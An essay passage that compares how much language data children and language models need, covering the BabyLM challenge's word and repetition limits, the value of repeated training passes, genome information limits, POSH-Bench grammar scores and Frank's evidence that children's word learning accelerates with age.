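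The unit is fundamentally unsuited to comparing how much data two learners received, because it measures the result of learning. Dividing that result by the input gives a yield, or how much the learner kept from each word or byte, but calculating the yield already requires a unit for the input. The table uses the higher capacity for the model, Frank's upper bound for the words the child hears, and LeCun's current figures for bytes.

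| | Child at four | Model with 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Retained, at most | 576 million bits | 28.8 billion bits |
| Words received | 48 million | 11.25 trillion |
| Bits retained per word | 12 | 0.0026 |
| Bytes received | 1.15 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 4.5 × 10<sup>13</sup> |
| Bits retained per byte | 0.000005 | 0.00064 |

The child retains about 4,700 times as much per word as the model, while the model retains nearly 130 times as much per byte as the child. Even when the calculation includes the learners' storage, which learner comes out ahead still depends on whether the data is counted in words or bytes.

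We also can't work backwards from storage to input because once a model is full, more training text can't increase the amount it stores. If developers trained the same model on 30 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion, its capacity would still be 28.8 billion bits and its yield per token would halve, even if it became better at everything they tested.

The amount a learner retains sets a minimum for the amount it received, since nobody can learn more from data than the data contains. But this minimum is usually far too low to be useful. At Frank's lower bound, the child has heard 4.8 million words. As text compressed to 1 bit per character, those words would take up about 29 million bits, about 18 times the minimum set by the estimate for her English.

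The number of bits also doesn't determine how much evidence a learner needs. One bit is enough to record whether the neighbour's dog bites, and a child might learn it from a single warning or from months of visits. Mollica and Piantadosi estimate that a child learns 697 bits of English grammar, so she has to find the right system among about 10<sup>210</sup> possibilities. She may need millions of words if the sentences that rule out the wrong systems are rare.

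## Counting rules: repeats, starting points and matched tests

As with images, a total of words depends on whether repeats count. A model that goes through a corpus of 100 million words ten times has received 100 million words if repeats don't count, or a billion if they do. To compare the model with a child, researchers also have to agree on when to start counting each learner's data and what both must do to show what they have learned.

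### The BabyLM limits

The organisers of the BabyLM challenge have had to write rules for this. Every year since 2023, they have invited researchers to train language models on roughly as much language as a child or teenager gets. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets two limits for each of the main English tracks.

| Track | Words in the corpus, at most | Words processed, counting repeats, at most |
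|---|---|---|
| Strict-Small | 10 million | 100 million |
| Strict | 100 million | 1 billion |

The smaller corpus is within Frank's range of 4.8 million to 48 million words for a four-year-old. But a model that uses its full allowance processes at least twice as many words as the child has heard. In the larger track, it processes at least 20 times as many.

The first two editions of the BabyLM Challenge did not limit passes over the training data. The 2023 winner, ELC-BERT, made more than 2,000. *Exploring smaller batch sizes for a high-performing BabyLM model architecture* (2025) reports that most of the design's advantage disappeared without the extra training time. Mueller, Ross and colleagues (2024) report in *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* that entries that used more computing scored higher on average.

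The organisers then introduced the second limit because they thought it implausible that a child would encounter every sentence hundreds of times, and because they wanted to reduce the advantage of well-funded teams. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reported that the link between computing and scores disappeared in both main tracks in the third edition. The entries and some of the tests had also changed, so the limit may not be the only reason.

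The limit is in words because a "pass" can mean different things. In the third edition, the organisers' own image-and-text models made four passes. Each pass covered 50 million words of plain text once and 50 million words of captions four times, so the four passes came to a billion words.

The rules also have to specify whose words count. Under the 2026 rules, a small model may learn from text that a larger model writes for it, and both that text and the small model's own output count towards its limit. The larger model's training words don't count, which seems fair, since a child's total doesn't include everything their mother has read. They do count, however, if the small model copies the larger one's probabilities for each word.

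A child's own speech raises a similar question, because estimates of what children hear usually leave it out, while the transcripts used to train models often include it. Feng and Frank removed the child's speech from the training data of ten families. Their models then predicted new speech 0.26 bits per word worse than when the researchers removed the same amount of speech at random. Scores on a grammar test hardly changed.

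### What another pass is worth

If a repeated word taught a model as much as a new one, the billion would be the right total. If it taught nothing, the 100 million would be. In 2023, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained many models on repeated text and fitted a formula for the amount of new text that would have had the same effect:

value of all passes = 1 + R* × (1 − e<sup>−R/R*</sup>)

R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a constant of about 15.4. The result is an equivalent amount of new text, measured in passes.

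| Passes through the same text | Equivalent passes through new text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 7.8 |
| 40 | 15.2 |
| 2,000 | 16.4 |

*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) summarizes their finding that up to four passes through the same data are almost as useful as the same amount of new data, and that the gains shrink rapidly after that. By this formula, ten passes through 100 million words are worth about 780 million new words.

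Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, found that the formula fails after enough passes. They trained models on 200 million tokens, or about 150 million words, close to the size of the larger BabyLM corpus. Extra passes helped at first but eventually made the models worse at predicting new text, because they had fitted their training text too closely. The formula can't produce such a decline. Muennighoff and colleagues had already noticed this decline and left out most of the runs that showed it.

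Kim and colleagues delayed the decline with much stronger weight decay, which pulls the parameters towards zero and makes memorising harder. Their larger models needed about 30 times the usual weight decay. The best number of passes was then 16 for the two smaller models and 8 for the two larger ones. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models helped further. They estimate that ordinary training would need 5.17 times as much data to match the best combination, but this figure is extrapolated to infinitely many models of infinite size.

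*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) found that the value of repeated data also depends on the batch size, meaning how much text the program processes between updates to its parameters. Cutting the text into different sequences on each pass was one of several changes that made repetition more useful. Because the value of repetition varies with these settings, no fixed number of repeated words is equivalent to one new word.

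A fivefold reduction is impressive engineering, but it is small compared with the gap between models and children. If it held for a corpus of 30 trillion tokens, the ratio of the model's data to that of a child at Frank's upper bound would fall from 470,000 to about 91,000.

### Do children get repeats?

Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs*, object that even the capped models have an unfair advantage. The models they reviewed mostly made 3 to 10 passes over their data, while an infant is exposed to hers only once. In the first two editions, the BabyLM organisers had defended unlimited passes by arguing that people can keep learning from what they remember hearing. Bazin and colleagues say the organisers never justified this claim, although it assumes a lot about how children learn grammar.

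Children hear a lot of repetition. An adult may say "Shall we put your shoes on? Let's put your shoes on. Shoes on!" in a few seconds. But the words differ a little each time, and each repetition counts toward the child's total. When a model makes a second pass over its corpus, it gets exactly the same sentences again, and the corpus total doesn't change.

The brain may do something like a second pass on its own. In 1994, the neuroscientists Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton reported that hippocampal cells that fired together while a rat explored tended to fire together again while it slept. Researchers call this replay. DeepMind's Atari program used an engineered version, going back over its stored frames about eight times. *Sleep-Consolidated Language Modeling*, by Shamoun, Yadlapati and colleagues, contrasts repeated passes with what people do, which it describes as consolidating difficult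 memories during sleep.

A rough calculation shows how much replay would be needed to match ten passes:

1. 48 million words at 150 words a minute = about 5,300 hours of speech
2. Nine replays of everything = 48,000 hours
3. Hours asleep by age four = 35,000 − 16,000 = 19,000

If the replay happened only during sleep, it would have to fill every sleeping hour and run two and a half times faster than speech. Replay in rats often runs several times faster than the original experience, so this speed is conceivable. But nobody has shown that a child's brain replays every sentence she hears, and replay seems more likely to be selective.

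The best rule is to leave replay out of the child's total and repeated passes out of the machine's, and to report the number of passes separately. Neither adds new evidence about the language. This matters for the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument. If a model learns a rule after ten passes through a child-sized corpus, the corpus must have contained enough evidence for that learner. Bazin and colleagues are right that this doesn't show a child could learn the rule from hearing everything once.

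### What a child inherits

A newborn's brain already has a structure that evolution shaped, whereas an LLM's parameters usually start as random numbers. The length of the genome gives an upper limit on how much information a child can inherit in her DNA:

1. One copy of the human genome has about 3.1 billion letters.
2. There are four possible letters, so each needs 2 bits, or 6.2 billion bits in all.
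3. 6.2 billion bits ÷ 8 = 775 million bytes, or about 0.8 gigabytes.

A person has two nearly identical copies of the genome, so the second adds little information. The amount of useful information is probably much smaller than the genome's length suggests, because most of the letters seem to make little difference to the body, and many of those that matter are for building livers and bones. An onion's genome is about five times as long as a human's, so we can't judge what an organism knows by the length of its genome.

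The limit does rule out the idea that children inherit a finished brain. Zheng and Meister put the number of synapses at 10<sup>14</sup>, about 16,000 for every bit of the genome. Genes can supply rules for wiring a brain, and perhaps some strong expectations about faces or speech, but they can't specify each connection individually.

The human genome's 0.8 gigabytes can't measure how much data evolution used, for the same reason that a model's file size can't measure the size of its training corpus. Natural selection reduces an animal's whole life to how many surviving offspring it leaves. A fear of snakes might take very few bits to inherit, even if a huge number of animals died before it spread.

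A critic could make evolution's share of the data almost any size. If each ancestor in a single line going back 500 million years had a child's waking hours and LeCun's current rate for the optic nerves, their eyes would together have received about 10<sup>22</sup> bytes, more than 100 million times as much as his text corpus. Almost none of those bytes reached the child, so adding them to her total would be like adding every failed experiment in the history of computing to a model's corpus.

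The model does inherit something from the people who designed it. A few hundred lines of code can define a small language model, but researchers chose its structure and settings by training many earlier models. Kim and colleagues, for example, searched for the best learning rate, weight decay and number of passes. A model's total normally includes only the words in the final run. Gul and colleagues acknowledge that richer teams can still afford more of these trials.

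Where to start counting therefore depends on the question. The dispute over inborn grammar is about what a child inherits, so counting should start with the individual child. A few months either way hardly matter. A baby can hear muffled speech in the womb, but even three months at Frank's highest rate would add only 3 million words.

### Comparing a model with an adult learner

Like the people who tried Frostbite, an adult learning a new card game doesn't start from scratch, so a network with random parameters is a poor match. It would be better to compare the adult with a trained LLM and count only the text about the game, whether the LLM gets it through further training or in a prompt.

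Kim and colleagues tested something close to this with mathematics. They took already trained models, trained them further on repeated passes through 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, and combined them. The combination did better than a model trained on the full 73 billion tokens in the ordinary way. But 4 billion tokens are about 3 billion words, more than seven times everything a well-read 20-year-old has heard or read, so further training still seems to use far more text than an adult student could.

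A model can learn much faster from a prompt, for example by reading the rules of a game once and then playing by them. But this ability seems to require training on a large corpus. Charpentier and colleagues found that models trained within the BabyLM limits couldn't reliably learn from prompts, and they cite earlier work in which the necessary mechanism appeared only after 2.5 billion to 5 billion tokens.

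Counting only the prompt makes an LLM look very efficient, while counting its whole training corpus makes it look very wasteful. A fair comparison should include both an adult's childhood and a model's earlier training, or neither.

### Same number of words, different tests

The second BabyLM challenge shows how much a result depends on the test. The winner, GPT-BERT, trained on at most 100 million words. It scored 86.1% on BLiMP, a grammar test that pairs each grammatical sentence with a slightly different ungrammatical one. That was within 2.5 percentage points of the human score. A version trained on 10 million words scored 81.2%. On a test of basic world knowledge, where guessing would give 50%, the version trained on the larger corpus scored 58.4%, and most other entries did no better than chance.

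So 100 million words were nearly enough for human-level grammar, by one measure, and hardly enough to begin learning about the world.

Even the scoring program can affect results. Several teams first reported 60 to 70% on the world-knowledge test, probably because the program always chose the same answer when a model gave both sentences equal probability. When Mueller and colleagues made it choose at random, most scores dropped to between 50 and 60%. They had also removed test questions containing words that were rare or missing in the training data, since failures on those would be weak evidence about the learner.

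A test can also be too easy for a model trained on a huge corpus. Wilcox, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Bigger is not always better*, point out that web text probably includes linguistics articles that discuss the sentences researchers use as tests. They accept some differences between children and models, such as models receiving text already divided into words. But they argue that a model can provide evidence in the dispute over inborn grammar only if it gets no more examples of the construction being tested than a child typically would.

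### POSH-Bench and the evidence for grammar

*A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* calls its test POSH-Bench. The three smaller training sets represent low, middle and high estimates of what a child has heard by age five, and the largest represents early adolescence. The test has 4,500 pairs of sentences covering four parts of English grammar:

- **Question formation** covers questions such as "Will the man who did read the book leave?"
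- **Islands** are phrases from which a question word can't move, so "Who did he trust after seeing Jack?" is fine but "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" is not.
- **Binding** determines who "herself" refers to in "The boy said the girl likes herself."
- ***Wanna*** can replace "want to" in "When do you wanna laugh?" but not in "Who do you wanna laugh?"

The table gives the percentage of pairs in which GPT-2-style models preferred the grammatical sentence. Guessing would score 50%.

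| Training text | Islands | Question formation | Binding | *Wanna* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million words | 67.9 | 55.0 | 53.4 | 64.9 |
| 30 million words | 78.9 | 53.3 | 57.3 | 61.5 |
| 50 million words | 76.2 | 54.1 | 62.1 | 75.2 |
| 100 million words | 81.5 | 51.9 | 73.1 | 92.1 |
| OpenAI's GPT-2, 40 gigabytes of web text | 95.1 | 78.7 | 77.5 | 43.6 |

Training on more words improved scores on islands and binding, but not on question formation for corpora smaller than GPT-2's. GPT-2 was trained on several billion words and still scored below chance on *wanna*, perhaps because people seldom write the word. A model that only counts sequences of up to five words scored 77.4% on *wanna* after training on 10 million words, so a model can do fairly well on that part without having learned the rule.

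The researchers also removed every sentence that directly demonstrated one of the rules. These sentences made up about 0.2% of the corpus for question formation and 0.07% for binding. Removing them did not lower the models' average scores, so the models must have learned whatever they learned from other sentences. This is a problem for measuring a child's evidence by counting the sentences that directly demonstrate a rule.

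The type of text had mixed effects. The paper concludes that child-oriented text was better than Wikipedia for binding, question formation and *wanna*. But in its scores for GPT-2-style models, Wikipedia did better on question formation at every size, with 60.4% against 51.9% at 100 million words.

Finally, the researchers gave some models a head start. One group trained first on strings of nested brackets. Another favoured recent words less and less as training went on, to imitate a child's growing memory. A third learned to direct its attention along the grammatical structure of each sentence. The third group did best on general grammar tests, but no head start consistently improved results on POSH-Bench. The researchers found the grammatical structure with a ready-made parser, which had its own training data. In the first BabyLM challenge, language data used to train helper software counted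 towards the data limit, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025).

Earlier studies of children show rapid improvement on the same kinds of sentence. Children's accuracy on binding rose from 57.5% soon after their fourth birthday to 89.4% soon after their sixth. Accuracy on question formation was 38% in a younger group, aged about three to four and a half, and 80% in an older group, aged up to nearly six.

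Those percentages aren't directly comparable to the models' scores. The children had to produce sentences or act them out with toys, which is harder than choosing between two sentences, so a child's 38% may reflect more knowledge than a model's 52%. Bazin and colleagues cite a related objection, that people can judge a sentence without seeing a nearly identical alternative beside it. POSH-Bench gives good evidence about how models improve with more text, but only rough evidence about how far behind children they are.

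### Children's accelerating returns

In a 2026 comparison, Frank found that children get more from each word as they grow, while language models don't. He used records of 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months from three American collections, one Norwegian and one Japanese. Each child's parents had completed a standard checklist on at least three occasions, ticking the words the child said.

Frank started from a common picture of word learning in which each word is a bucket, and a drop falls in each time a child hears the word. When the bucket is full, the child knows the word. He asked whether the drops stay the same size as the child grows.

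In his model, the probability that a child says a particular word depends on her ability, θ, and the word's difficulty, δ:

P = e<sup>θ − δ</sup> / (1 + e<sup>θ − δ</sup>)

Her ability grows with her age in months, t:

θ(t) = ξ + κ log(t / 18) + log(H)

ξ is the child's general efficiency at 18 months, and H is a constant, the number of hours she is awake each month. The exponent κ is the important part. If κ is 1, the drops never change size, and if it is greater than 1, later drops are bigger.

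For example, suppose an 18-month-old has a 10% chance of saying "spoon", or odds of 1 to 9. By 24 months she is a third older and has heard about a third more language. If κ were 1, her odds would rise by a third, to a probability of 13%. In the largest American collection, κ was 11.5, which would multiply her odds by (24/18)<sup>11.5</sup>, or about 27, and raise the probability to 75%.

Across the five collections, κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. The model with κ fixed at 1 fitted badly, predicting that children would not learn some words on the toddlers' checklist until age 21. Frank also used earlier checklists to predict later ones for 371 Norwegian children. With five earlier checklists, allowing for acceleration improved the prediction for 92% of the children.

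He then trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of transcribed speech from children's homes. For each of about 600 words, he measured how its predictability improved with training and fitted a curve whose steepness corresponds to κ. The values clustered around 1, both when he tested one model repeatedly during training and when he trained separate models on 18 amounts of text, from half a million words upwards. The second method matters because the models went through their text up to 20 times, so progress within one run reflects both new words and repeats.

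Returns from more data were steady for the models but grew for the children. Each doubling of the text removed about 20% of the model error that more training could still remove, whether the model had seen a million words or ten million.

Frank gives several possible reasons. As children grow, their memory improves and they recognise words faster, so they get more from each sentence. They also use the words they know to work out new ones. If there is a cup and a whisk on the table, a child who knows "cup" can guess which object is the "whisk". Language models don't mature in this way, and Frank thinks it's unclear whether ordinary training gives them a similar growing skill at inference.

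He cautions that the result comes from how well a statistical model fits, not from an experiment that changed children's experience. Parents reported what their children said, so some of the growth may reflect children talking more rather than knowing more words. He also notes that the records can't reliably measure acceleration for an individual child.

Frank didn't record how much these children heard. He assumed a constant 561,000 words a month, based on 42 other children, and found no clear change with age in four further sets of recordings. If children did hear more as they grew, age would understate their experience and κ would be too high. But a modest increase wouldn't explain an exponent above 10.

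The two tests also differ, because saying a word aloud isn't the same as predicting it in a transcript. Frank applied the models' curve-fitting method to the children's records and still got values far above 1, which addresses the difference in statistics but not in tasks. The contrast is so large that I expect some of it to remain in a better-matched test, though the exact exponents may change.

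### Why a single ratio misleads

If Frank is right, a three-year-old learns more from each word than a one-year-old does, and how much more data a model needs than a child depends on how much they have to learn.

Suppose a child and a model have reached the same level, and we want to multiply each one's odds of knowing a word by ten. A model with κ of 1 needs ten times as much data, while a child with κ of 11.5 needs only 10<sup>1/11.5</sup>, or 1.22, times as much, which takes the child from 18 months to 22. The ratio of the model's data to the child's is then eight times what it was at the start. After another tenfold increase in the odds, it is 67 times the starting ratio.

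A learning curve shows this by giving a learner's score after each amount of data. On binding in POSH-Bench, a tenfold increase in words raised the models' score by about 20 points. Children gained about 32 points between their two age groups, while the total number of words they had heard grew by only about half. The tests differ, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but children clearly improve much more per extra word. In the head-camera experiments, too, the models were ahead at 12 months, and the children overtook them during the second year.

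Since the third edition, BabyLM entrants have had to submit copies of their models from many points in training, beginning with every million words up to 10 million. Charpentier and colleagues found that scores on grammatical sentence pairs rose steadily. Scores on forming the past tense of invented verbs such as "veed" did not change for the first 10 million to 50 million words, and then the models began to match people's choices more closely. Many models started well at tracking which objects were in which box, got worse and later recovered, so a single test partway through could have measured them at their lowest point.
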